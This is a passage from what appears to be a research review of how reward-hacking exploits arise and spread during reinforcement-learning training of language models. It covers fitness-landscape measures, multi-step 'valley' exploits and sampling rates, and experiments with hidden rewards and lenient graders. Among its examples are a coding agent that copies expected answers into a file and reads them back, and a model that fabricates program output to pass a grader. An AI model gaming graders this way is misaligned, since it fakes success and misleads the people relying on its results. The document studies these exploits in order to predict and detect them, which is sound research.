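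*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps programs instead of settings. A language model repeatedly rewrote algorithms, and an evolutionary search kept the better ones, with up to 2,000 evaluations per run. Two programs were neighbours if the model had generated one from the other. The paper describes the resulting landscapes as rugged and full of peaks, based mostly on plots and statistics about how densely the programs were connected.

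The distribution of scores differed greatly between tasks. For several routing and packing problems, about 80% of the programs scored within the best fifth of the range. Scores for Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, were bimodal, with most programs doing badly, a small group doing very well, and hardly any in between. An exploit in a coding task could easily produce the same pattern, as the stored answers in the grid-colouring problem do.

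The landscape also depended on which language model proposed the changes. On the travelling salesman problem, the network of programs from GLM-3-Turbo was about three times as dense as the one from DeepSeek-Chat. Newer models would presumably produce different networks. A landscape of generated programs therefore depends on both the task and the model, so the analysis would have to be repeated for each starting policy.

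### Problems that the measures misjudge

These measures have had some successes. Rodrigues and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design image-recognition networks. On handwritten digits, autocorrelation was higher for the kinds of change that made the search easier. Ye and colleagues found that hill climbing beat random search when tuning the settings of Batik, an image toolkit with a fairly smooth landscape, but not those of H2, a database with a more rugged one. The counterexamples are more informative about hidden exploits, because in several of them a small part of the landscape determined the outcome.

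The ridge function, which Jansen discusses, is the closest to an exploit. It scores strings of n zeros and ones, and the string of all ones scores highest. For almost all strings, the score is the number of zeros, so it rises with distance from the optimum. The exception is a path of n + 1 strings that runs from all zeros to all ones, changing the leftmost zero to a one at each step. Every string on the path outscores every string off it, and each step towards all ones raises the score. A hill climber moves towards all zeros until it reaches the path, at the all-zeros string if not before, and then follows the path to the optimum.

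With n = 25, only about one string in 1.3 million is on the path. Every other string's score equals its distance from the optimum, so the fitness-distance correlation is almost +1, the most deceptive value possible. The correlation describes nearly every string accurately, but it wrongly predicts that the search will miss the optimum.

Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, constructed a problem in which the correlation between score and distance from the optimum is essentially zero and a scatter plot of the two shows no useful pattern. The best string is again all ones. The score depends on how often the string switches between 0 and 1, so flipping every bit leaves the score essentially unchanged but turns a string close to the optimum into one far from it. A genetic algorithm that only recombined pairs of strings, cutting both at the same point and swapping the ends,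 found the optimum in all 200 runs with 24 bits. With 50 bits, it succeeded in 41% of runs, after sampling about a billionth of the possible strings.

The problem was easy because recombination joins long blocks of equal bits, but the distance measure counted single-bit changes. When Altenberg measured distance in recombinations instead, the correlation correctly indicated an easy problem. So did evolvability, the chance that a new string scores higher than its parents. This suggests that small text edits are a poor basis for measuring ruggedness in reinforcement learning, where training shifts probability between whole responses.

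Some measures can't distinguish a very hard problem from a trivial one. Jansen considers a landscape that is flat except for two high points, and its inverse, which is high everywhere except for two low points. The first is extremely hard to maximise and the second takes almost no effort, yet both have the same epistasis variance, a measure of how strongly the genes interact. Autocorrelation has the same weakness, because subtracting every score from 1 turns peaks into pits but leaves the variance and the correlation between neighbours unchanged.

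The search algorithm matters too. Iman and colleagues compared five ways to encode piano fingerings. All five landscapes were smooth, with lag-1 autocorrelations above 0.90. When the algorithms solved one piece at a time, differences in autocorrelation and correlation length were still related to performance. More neutrality tended to hurt genetic algorithms, strongly helped CMA-ES, and made little difference to a third family of algorithms. When the algorithms worked on two pieces together, neutrality mattered much more.

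A better formula probably won't remove these failures altogether. *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (2007) proves that no measure can predict difficulty in general and also run in polynomial time, unless certain assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. The theorem doesn't rule out measures that work on a restricted class of problems. Exploits might form such a class, but their rarity creates a more basic problem.

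### An exploit in one response per million

Suppose 30% of a policy's honest attempts at a task succeed, and further training can't improve this because the other problems are too hard for the model. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Suppose also that one response in a million, which would otherwise have failed, is an exploit that always scores 1.

Suppose the walk visits each response as often as the policy produces it, which favours the measures. Suppose also that the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.5 without the exploit, and that all of the exploit's neighbours fail. A score that is always 0 or 1 has variance m(1 − m), where m is its average. The exploit raises m from 0.3 to 0.300001, which raises the variance from 0.21 to about 0.2100004.

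For the autocorrelation, we also need the average product of two consecutive scores. It is 0.195 without the exploit, and it stays there because the exploit's neighbours score 0. The new autocorrelation is therefore

(0.195 − 0.300001²) / 0.2100004 ≈ 0.499996.

| Quantity | Without the exploit | With the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| Variance | 0.2100000 | 0.2100004 |
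| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.500000 | 0.499996 |
| Share of neutral steps | 0.790000 | 0.789998 |
| Highest average that a policy can reach | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The exploit changes each measure by a few millionths at most, but it more than triples the reward available to the policy, so training can reinforce it strongly once the policy samples it. Moving the exploit elsewhere in the landscape wouldn't make it much easier to detect, because the autocorrelation would shift by less than 0.00001 even if all its neighbours were honest successes.

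These figures are exact averages, and a real measurement would be much noisier. Iman and colleagues sampled 250,000 points for each encoding (50 walks of 5,000). A sample of that size would contain a quarter of one exploit on average. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, its sampling error would be roughly 0.002, several hundred times the change the exploit causes. Missing data can have even larger effects. In a synthetic test in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, leaving out half the variants reduced the measured autocorrelation from 0.115 to 0.055.

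Increasing the reward for the exploit makes it only slightly easier to detect. The exploit would have to score about 46 times as much as an honest success to raise the variance by even 1%, and a sample without any exploits would still contain no evidence of them. Jansen proves a similar result for a landscape with a single high point, using a measure of how strongly each bit interacts with the others. As the strings get longer, an estimate of this measure from any practical number of samples is almost certain to be zero, while the true value can be arbitrarily large.

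Measures based on peaks have the same difficulty. Fitness-distance correlation would require treating the exploit as the optimum, and even then only one in a million of the terms in the average would come from the exploit. A local optima network would include the exploit only if some climb ended there. Ye and colleagues call a problem easy if the best peak's basin covers more than 21% of the candidates, because 20 random starts then have a 99% chance of hitting it. If the exploit's basin contains only the exploit, 20 random starts have a 0.002% chance of hitting it.

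Ruggedness measures fail partly because they average over typical candidates, while an exploit can be extremely atypical and still come to dominate a policy's outputs. Ordinary random walks also don't sample text as a policy does. Almost every random string of words is gibberish and scores 0, so a walk through such strings would have zero variance and its autocorrelation would be undefined. A trained model may still produce one particular string in 1% of its rollouts, so an exploit's rarity among all possible texts is a poor guide to how soon training will sample it.

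### Measuring along the policy's own path

One response is to measure the part of the landscape that the policy visits, and work in evolutionary computing gives this some support. Rodrigues and colleagues used selective walks, in which each step goes to the best of three random neighbours, so that the walk resembles the search itself. Defoin Platel and colleagues compared random walks with adaptive walks, which keep moving to one of the fittest neighbours until no neighbour is fitter than the current point. The length of the adaptive walks correlated at 0.71 with how much of the solution the search found, while the random-walk measure appeared unrelated to it.

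Measuring ruggedness for a language model would first require a suitable definition of a step. Independent rollouts don't form a walk, so their order doesn't show which responses are neighbours. One option is to ask the model to revise its own responses, as Liu and colleagues did, but GRPO doesn't improve a response by revising it. A landscape of whole policies is closer to training, though each step takes much more compute to measure.

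The second requirement is a very large sample. The calculation above assumed that the walk followed the policy's own distribution, and the exploit still didn't show up. A 95% chance of seeing it even once would require about three million independent rollouts, roughly the number produced by 39 of the 300-step runs in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Evolvability wouldn't avoid the problem, because among the responses that improve the score, honest successes would outnumber exploits by 300,000 to one.

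The sample would also need labels, because all of these measures use only the proxy reward, which is the same for an exploit that scores 1 and a legitimate success. Telling them apart requires a withheld test suite, a human reviewer or some other approximation of the true reward. Once we have a large enough sample with reliable labels, we can count the exploits. The count gives the propensity, one of the two factors in exposure, and is much easier to interpret than a change in the sixth decimal place of an autocorrelation.

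Even a good measurement of the starting policy could become outdated. As training makes some kinds of response more likely, the policy visits a different part of the landscape, and an exploit that was extremely rare at the start may become common enough to sample. Mohan and colleagues handled a similar problem by repeating their measurements at several points in training. Doing this for rare exploits would multiply the already large number of rollouts.

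Measuring ruggedness near a known exploit is more practical. An experimenter could score partial versions of the exploit, provided that they resemble programs the policy might write. Like planting, this can't reveal exploits that nobody has thought of. The results would be more useful for exploits that need several dependent actions, because the policy can skip the partial versions of an exploit that fits in a single response.

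No study yet appears to have used a ruggedness measure to predict reward hacking. Iman and colleagues provide some of the closest work, relating ruggedness and neutrality to the performance of particular search algorithms, but they study piano fingering and report correlations. A direct test would need many training runs with known exploits and recorded onsets, and measurements of each starting policy before training. The ruggedness measure would have to improve on a forecast based on the exploit's propensity alone.

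## Crossing a valley to reach a multi-step exploit

Some exploits raise the reward only when several steps are combined, and one step alone may lower it. Suppose a coding agent has a limited number of actions per task. In step A, it uses some of them to copy the expected answers into a file. In step B, it writes a program that looks for such a file and returns any answers it finds there. Step A alone lowers the score because it leaves fewer actions for the real solution, and step B alone doesn't change the score, but the two steps together earn full marks.

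Biologists have studied the same problem in evolution. They have worked out how long a population takes to acquire two mutations that are each harmful or useless alone but beneficial together. Their formulas don't transfer directly to a policy, but they help identify what the wait depends on.

### How populations cross valleys

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) models a population of N asexual individuals. An individual with neither of two mutations, A and B, has a fitness of 1. A alone lowers fitness to 1 − δ, but A and B together raise it to 1 + s. In each generation, each individual without A acquires it at rate μ₀, and each individual with A acquires B at rate μ₁.

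In step-by-step fixation, A spreads through the whole population by chance, despite its cost, and B then arises and spreads by selection. The descendants of a single carrier of A take over the population with probability

ρ = (e^δ − 1)/(e^(Nδ) − 1),

and the expected wait in generations is about

1/(Nμ₀ρ) + 1/(Nμ₁(s + δ)).

The first term is the wait for a carrier of A whose descendants take over, and the second is the wait for a successful B. If A reduces fitness by 1%, ρ is about 0.6% in a population of 100 but less than one in two million in a population of 1,000. Crossing a valley this way is therefore realistic only for small populations. Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues (2010), in *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys*, add that each mutation spreads or dies out before the next appears only if the mutation rate is far below 1/N².

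If A has no effect on fitness, it spreads by neutral drift, and a single carrier's descendants take over a population of size N with probability 1/N. About Nμ₀ new carriers appear per generation, so the wait for one whose descendants take over is roughly 1/μ₀ generations, regardless of population size. This holds while N is below 1/√(μ₁s). In larger populations, B usually arises before A has spread.

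That faster route is stochastic tunnelling. A few individuals carry A, one of their descendants acquires B, and the double mutant spreads while A on its own is still rare. Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells*, trace an explicit formula for its rate to Iwasa and colleagues in 2004. In the notation of Weissman and colleagues, a carrier of A founds a successful line with probability

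p = [−δ + √(δ² + 2(2 − δ)μ₁s)]/(2 − δ).

When δ and μ₁s are small, this has two simple limits:

- p ≈ √(μ₁s) if δ is much smaller than 2√(μ₁s), so that A is nearly neutral.
- p ≈ μ₁s/δ if δ is much larger than 2√(μ₁s).

The expected wait is then about 1/(Nμ₀p). For this formula to apply, the population must be large enough that p exceeds ρ, and new carriers of A must be rare enough that Nμ₀ is well below 1. The benefit s must also be much larger than 1/N and much smaller than 1.

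The square root arises because a few families of carriers last a long time by chance. A family lasts T generations with probability about 1/T, but a family that lasts this long grows to about T members and so has about T² opportunities to acquire B. When A puts its carriers at a disadvantage, selection stops families from growing much beyond 1/δ members, which removes most of these opportunities.

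Suppose N = 100,000, μ₀ = 10⁻⁶, μ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and s = 0.1. If A is neutral, p is about 0.32% and tunnelling takes about 3,200 generations. If A lowers fitness by 3%, p falls to 0.033% and tunnelling takes about 30,000 generations, while step-by-step fixation would effectively never happen. With these mutation rates and this benefit, tunnelling becomes faster than step-by-step fixation at a population of roughly 320 if A is neutral and 150 if it lowers fitness by 3%.

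How much each step lowers fitness matters even more in longer sequences. With the same numbers, adding another neutral step to a two-step path makes success only about six times less likely, if the population is large enough. Adding another step that lowers fitness by 3% makes it about 300 times less likely. Weissman and colleagues also found that if K harmful mutations can occur in any order, tunnelling is K! times as fast as when only one order works. Gokhale and colleagues found a smaller benefit when the mutations fix one at a time across a deep valley. Most of the wait is then for the first harmful mutation, so having K to choose from makes the crossing about K times as fast.

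### Length and depth in search algorithms

Search algorithms can also jump over a valley or walk through it. An elitist algorithm never gives up its best candidate for a worse one, so it has to jump. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares elitist algorithms with ones that sometimes accept a worse candidate. It tests them on a path of bit strings where the score falls from d₁ to 0 over ℓ₁ steps, then rises to a higher value d₂ over ℓ₂ steps.

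The elitist algorithm flips each of n bits with probability 1/n and keeps the result only if it scores at least as high as before. To leave the first peak, it must land on the far slope at a point no lower than its start. The nearest such point is

ℓ* = ℓ₁ + ⌈d₁ℓ₂/d₂⌉

steps away, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The expected number of evaluations grows as n^ℓ*, provided that the whole path is no longer than √n/4.

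The Metropolis algorithm flips one bit at a time. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a loss of x with probability e^(−αx). Its expected number of evaluations is at most of the order of

n × e^(αd₁(1 + 1/ℓ₁)) + nℓ₂.

The lower bound has the same form, with a minus sign in front of 1/ℓ₁. An algorithm modelled on step-by-step fixation has similar bounds.

With n = 10,000, ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ = 3, d₁ = 3, d₂ = 6 and α = 1, these orders of magnitude work out as follows, ignoring constant factors:

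| Valley | Elitist algorithm | Metropolis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10²⁰ | about 600,000 |
| Both heights doubled | 10²⁰ | about 30 million |
| Both lengths doubled | 10³⁶ | about 400,000 |

The time the elitist algorithm takes to cross a valley depends on the valley's length, while for Metropolis it depends mainly on depth. Length still has some effect on Metropolis because α must be large enough for the algorithm to climb reliably. The bounds require α times the drop per step to stay above some constant, so αd₁ must grow with ℓ₁ when the valley is very long.

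*Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) argues that it is hard to find landscapes where accepting losses helps. One is Cliff, where every point on the local peak has about n/3 neighbours from which ordinary hill climbing easily reaches the best solution. In Jump, another test problem, hill climbing from almost anywhere leads back to the local peak.

Policy-gradient training fits neither category. It samples low-scoring responses all the time but then makes them less likely, so it has no mechanism for crossing a valley step by step. It can still reach the exploit in one jump, and how hard this is depends on how often the policy produces all the steps together.

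The compact genetic algorithm is more similar to reinforcement learning. It maintains a probability model over candidates and updates it after comparing two samples. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Non-Elitism Meets Time-Linkage Problems*, proved that an elitist algorithm almost always gets stuck on a problem where earlier choices affect later scores, while the compact genetic algorithm finds the optimum in an expected time of order n³ log n. This result is encouraging for methods that search with a distribution, but it covers only one specially constructed problem.

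### A two-step exploit in reinforcement learning

In the coding example, let honest work earn 0.6, step A alone 0.5, both steps together 1.0, and step B alone 0.6. Call the probabilities of the two steps a and b, and suppose that the policy chooses them independently. A rollout with step A earns on average

0.5(1 − b) + 1.0b = 0.5 + 0.5b,

while a rollout without it earns 0.6. Training therefore makes A less likely until b passes 0.2.

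Suppose A starts at 2% and B at 1%, with 256 rollouts per step as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. One rollout in 5,000 contains both, so the first one appears after about 20 training steps on average. About 100 rollouts contain A in that time, and A lowers the reward of nearly all of them. If training first cuts A tenfold, to 0.2%, the average wait becomes about 200 steps. If it cuts A a hundredfold, a 300-step run has a 14% chance of producing the combination.

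One joint success wouldn't stop training from making A less likely. Among 100 rollouts that contain A, about 99 lose 0.1 each and one gains 0.4, so the losses outweigh the gain by about 25 to 1.

The original version of GRPO can make this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that every behaviour always earns exactly its stated reward, and that seven of eight rollouts are honest. The eighth rollout's scaled advantage is −2.65 if it takes only step A and +2.65 if it takes both steps. A loss of 0.1 therefore counts as much as a gain of 0.4, so when A is rare, b has to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.2 before training favours A.

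The policy could avoid the loss by learning B first. The average reward over all rollouts is

0.6 − 0.1a + 0.5ab,

which never falls as b rises. Once b is above 0.2, raising a also increases the reward. So the example contains a valley only for a search that must take A before B. For a policy that can learn them in either order, the obstacle is closer to a plateau. The trouble is that B's early advantage is tiny. At the starting probabilities, rollouts with B earn 0.01 more than rollouts without it, while rollouts with A earn 0.095 less than rollouts without it.

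We can follow this race with the two update rules from the plateau calculation, using exact averages instead of samples. The outcome depends on whether the policy has a single probability for B or can learn a separate one for B after A:

| Update rule | Probability of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | Single or separate | A falls to about one in a billion before B reaches 20% |
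| Multiplicative | Single | A disappears and B stalls at about 1.1% |
| Multiplicative | Separate after A | A falls to about 1.3%, then recovers |

With a step size of 1, the plain gradient takes more than 10 billion updates to reach the turning point, too many for any real run. Multiplicative updates are much faster, but they also eliminate A exponentially fast. Multiplicative updates reach the exploit only if the policy can learn to do B specifically after A. Even then, a real run would have to estimate the advantage of B after A from the few rollouts that contain A.

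Sexual reproduction can bring A and B together from different parents, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a little recombination speeds up valley crossing, but a lot slows it down. The effect reverses when the recombination rate roughly equals the benefit of having both mutations. A policy with a single probability for B resembles a population with heavy recombination, because each rollout draws the two steps separately.

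Treating A and B as independent is probably too pessimistic for a language model, because a model that has just saved a file of answers (A) is quite likely to write a program that reads it (B). If B follows A half the time, rollouts with A earn 0.75 on average, and training reinforces A from the start. If 2% of rollouts include A, the first training step would have two or three rollouts with both.

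### Where the analogy breaks down

A policy clearly resembles a varied population in that it can place some probability on both sides of a valley at once. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, crossing is extremely rare in populations where one genotype dominates, but much easier in populations spread over many genotypes. A policy that already samples the full exploit at a low rate is like the second kind of population, because it can discover the reward for A and B together without first replacing honest work with A.

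In Weissman and colleagues' model, though, mutation keeps producing new carriers of A at a steady rate, however harmful A is. In a large population, their number settles at about Nμ₀/δ. Policy-gradient training has no such steady source of A, because each penalty makes A less likely in the next batch. Exploration methods such as novelty search could maintain some supply, but plain training tends to remove the intermediate step needed to reach the exploit.

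Reinforcement learning also has no direct equivalent of a family of carriers. In biology, B can arise in any descendant of an individual with A, so a long-lived family has many chances to acquire it. A new rollout starts from the prompt, without the file that an earlier rollout created, and inherits only whatever small change the earlier rollout made to the weights. The formula √(μ₁s) relies on long-lived families, so it can't be applied directly.

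The numbers don't satisfy the formula's conditions either. If we treat 256 rollouts as a population and the 2% probability of A as a mutation rate, Nμ₀ is about 5, but the formula requires it to be well below 1. Haeno and colleagues point out that the earlier tunnelling formulas become inaccurate at high mutation rates. A corrected formula would still treat the supply of A as constant.

Pretraining can remove the valley. A language model's pretraining data may include thousands of programs that save data to a file and read it back, so the model can write both steps in a single rollout without having been rewarded for either. It might do so far more often than we would expect from the number of steps. A ten-step exploit that follows a familiar pattern could be easier to find than a two-step exploit that combines unfamiliar actions.

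Training on one prompt also changes the policy's behaviour on others. Suppose that on some tasks the model already does B reliably, so adding A raises the reward by 0.4, and that on all the others A lowers the reward by 0.095. If the updates carried over perfectly between tasks, training would make A more likely on every task once the first group made up about 19% of the batch. The policy could then learn A from the first group and use it on the others, even though training on the others alone would have suppressed it.

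The order of tasks could matter for the same reason. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) models populations whose environment alternates between phases. It separately treats the case where the intermediate types are unfit in every phase, because even short-term growth of an intermediate type complicates the crossing. A curriculum that begins with tasks where A is harmless could preserve A until B becomes common.

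Random noise in the grader helps less. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* found that differences in fitness between genetically identical individuals speed up valley crossing if they last for several generations, because they weaken selection against the harmful intermediate. Grader noise that changes from one rollout to the next doesn't persist like this, and it averages out over many updates. Lasting differences between prompts are a closer parallel.

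### Evidence of a true valley crossing

A sudden rise in the hack rate is poor evidence that training has crossed a valley. Crossings in the changing-environment model are very rare but quick once they begin, so a crossing during training would probably also appear as a sudden rise. But a rare one-step exploit on a plateau produces the same curve. Showing that the full exploit spread while A alone stayed rare doesn't help either, because tunnelling can occur without a valley, as Ashcroft, Michor and Galla (2014) stress in *Stochastic tunneling and metastable states during the somatic evolution of cancer*.

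To show convincingly that training crossed a valley, experimenters would need to score the partial versions of the exploit in every order of its steps, since one order without a loss is enough to avoid the valley. In the coding example, testing only A would suggest a valley and miss the way around it, which is to start with B. They would also have to measure how often B follows A, because the scores alone don't determine whether training favours A.

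Researchers could then use the training record to distinguish between two kinds of crossing. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) notes that in step-by-step fixation the whole population moves to a lower fitness before climbing again, whereas in tunnelling most of it never enters the valley. A policy that crossed by fixation would produce A in most of its rollouts while its average reward fell from 0.6 towards 0.5, and the reward would rise again only after B became common. A temporary fall in reward isn't enough to establish fixation, since harder tasks or an unstable update can also cause one. The same caution applies to runs where hacking declined and later returned.

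To test whether the penalty for A was the obstacle, an experimenter could train again from the same starting policy, with A alone now earning 0.6 and all other rewards unchanged. If rarity was the only problem, the first joint success should still take about 20 steps. If the penalty had been training the policy out of doing A, the wait might fall from about 200 steps to about 20. Each version would need several runs, because the wait for a rare event varies widely by chance.

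As a second test, the experimenter could plant B at different rates. A should become rarer when B follows it less often than the break-even rate, and more common when B follows it more often. If A spreads in both cases, either the partial scores are wrong or training on other prompts is reinforcing A. Even if A behaves as predicted, the test shows only that A was an intermediate step that lowered reward on its own. To show that training crossed a true valley, the experimenter would also have to rule out routes on which the average reward never falls, which may not be possible in a network with billions of weights.

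## How an exploit is sampled for the first time

Training can't reinforce an exploit until it appears in a rollout, even if the exploit fits in a single response and the policy doesn't have to pass through lower-reward behavior to reach it. How long it takes to appear depends mainly on the exploit's propensity, which is how often the starting policy produces it.

### The wait for the first sample

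Suppose each rollout has the same probability p of being the exploit, independently of the others. The first n rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to a chosen probability α and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − α)/p for small p.

The average wait is 1/p rollouts. The chance of having sampled the exploit reaches 50% after about 0.69/p rollouts and 95% after about 3/p. The table converts these numbers of rollouts into training steps.

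| Propensity | Steps for an even chance, 128 rollouts per step | Same, 256 rollouts | Same, 1,024 rollouts | Chance within 300 steps of 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 3 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 55 | 28 | 7 | 99.95% |
| 0.001% | 542 | 271 | 68 | 54% |
| 0.0001% | about 5,400 | about 2,700 | about 680 | 7% |

A run of this size will almost certainly sample the exploit at least once if the exploit's propensity is 0.01%. The chance is about even at 0.001% and low at 0.0001%. Larger batches reduce the expected number of training steps before the first sample, but not the expected number of rollouts.

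The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but training can easily change it. Suppose p starts at 0.001% and halves every 50 steps as the policy gets better at honest work. With 256 rollouts per step, the expected number of exploits over an infinitely long run is about 0.19, so the chance of ever sampling one is about 17%. If p stayed constant, a long enough run would almost certainly sample one. A policy can therefore never sample an exploit even though the exploit's probability never reaches zero.

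### Groups that miss the exploit

GRPO updates the policy from small groups of rollouts, and most groups won't contain a rare exploit. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare success. They were interested in rare correct solutions, but their formula depends only on rewards, so it extends to exploits. If a rollout earns the reward with probability μ and is the exploit with probability τ, the chance for a group of N is

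(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that no rollout in the group contains the exploit. The other two terms remove the groups in which every rollout is an honest success or every rollout fails, since those groups produce no update.

If honest work succeeds 30% of the time and the exploit is sampled 1% of the time, the chance that a group contains both honest successes and failures but no exploit is 41% for groups of two, 87% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 28% for groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually contain the exploit. At sizes in between, most updates reinforce honest solutions and may make the exploit rarer.

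Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. With groups of two, the model solved 75.0% of test problems at least once in 256 attempts. This fell to 64.1% with groups of eight and rose to 70.1% with groups of 32. Accuracy on a single attempt was higher with the larger groups. Training apparently suppressed rare correct solutions most at the intermediate size. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, group size doesn't affect the chance of sampling an exploit in a given step, but it can affect how common the exploit remains later.

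Training can also sample an exploit without reinforcing it. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the other seven rollouts in a group of eight all succeed about 70% of the time, and the exploit then gets no advantage. As a result, the average wait for an exploit that training can reinforce is 3.3 times as long as the wait for the first sampled exploit. On a problem that the policy can't solve honestly, almost every sampled exploit leads to an update.

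### Secretly rewarded words

Prime Intellect tested the effect of propensity by secretly rewarding particular words in the output of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The reward was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where the visible reward measures performance on the stated task, the hidden reward is 1 if the response contains the chosen word, and w is a weight. The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

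The first set of runs, which includes the "Tuesday" run, used stories about an ancient forest. When several words carried a hidden reward at once, the words most closely associated with forests spread fastest. Prime Intellect then rewarded one word per run:

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
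| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rare exploits just take longer to emerge. But the evidence covers only moderately rare exploits. Even at its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in the run's 12,800 rollouts. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a million would probably not appear.

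Prime Intellect reports that each doubling of the starting rate saves three to five steps when the rate is above about 1%, and that the relationship flattens below that because an early search phase takes up most of the time. The table doesn't support the flattening very well. "Copper" and "Ocean" took almost equally long, but "Tuesday" was half as common as "Copper" and took more than twice as long. The wait for a first sample doesn't explain the difference, because at a rate of 0.16%, the first "Tuesday" should appear after about five steps on average and has a 95% chance of appearing within 15.

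The starting rates are uncertain. All six match whole counts out of 640 stories (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535). If those are the counts, the rate for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.004% and 0.9%. The three rarest words might also be in the wrong order. Prime Intellect reports no repeat runs, so chance may also have affected the waiting times.

The common words give some information about how exploits grow once the policy samples them regularly. "Midnight" started out five times rarer than "Forgotten" but took only 1.6 times as long to reach 50%. The plain softmax law predicts a ratio of 4.3, and the multiplicative law predicts 1.7. Two single runs aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the plain law overstates the delay in this setup.

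"Tuesday" may also have been slow because it fits badly into a story about an ancient forest. Training on it changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20 points. Prime Intellect interprets this to mean that the model had to write a different kind of story to fit the word in. Training on "copper" had almost no such effect, since a story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves.

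### The difficulty of the honest task

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect changed the visible task but kept the hidden word, "silver". For one prompt, the task was to write a short text about the benefits of exercise that met conditions such as having exactly five sentences and no commas.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
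|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or trivial. In both cases, the visible scores hardly differ between rollouts, so the hidden word accounts for nearly all of the advantage. When the visible reward can improve gradually, differences in the quality of honest work also affect the advantage. But this doesn't explain the 19-step gap between the last two rows, since the visible reward improved in both runs.

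A ban on the letter "v" also made "silver" spread faster, even though the word breaks the ban. Prime Intellect attributes this to the ban lowering the visible reward the model could achieve, since so many ordinary words contain a "v".

When the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rise began at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, even in an instruction not to write about them. Counting how often the model writes "silver" with each prompt before training would be a simple test of this.

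Prime Intellect divides a run into three phases. In the baseline phase, the hack rate and the variance of the hidden reward within groups are both close to zero. During the fast ramp, the hack rate climbs to about 50% over roughly 20 steps and the variance rises steeply. After liftoff, the word appears in most responses and the variance collapses because the rollouts in each group have become alike. The variance peaked within two steps of liftoff in every run where the word took over. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is always highest when the hack rate is 50%, so the peak comes too late to be an early warning.

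### Frequency and conditional advantage

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied trigger words that, unlike "silver", are connected with doing the visible task well or badly. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a grader that accepted any response that was correct or contained a chosen word. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 85.6% accuracy with a perfect grader, 64.3% when the grader also accepted "Certainly", and 0.6% when it also accepted "python".

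The model learned to open with "Certainly" and still mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python" it learned to write some code and then make up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this connection with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t,

C(t) = average true-reward advantage of the responses that contain t.

It is positive if responses containing the trigger are correct more often than the others. They estimated it for three-word phrases from 10,240 responses, then trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the results:

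| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent triggers ruined the model when their conditional advantage was negative, and made it level off below its potential when the advantage was positive. Rarer triggers spread alongside correct work when their conditional advantage was positive, and faded with little harm when it was negative.

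Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, summarise the finding by saying that damage follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The original paper names the two factors but doesn't multiply them, and a product doesn't fit the four examples. "To the result" has the largest product in absolute value, yet it did far less damage than "reason step by". Frequency seems to affect whether training picks up the trigger, while the sign of the conditional advantage seems to affect how much harm the trigger does afterwards.

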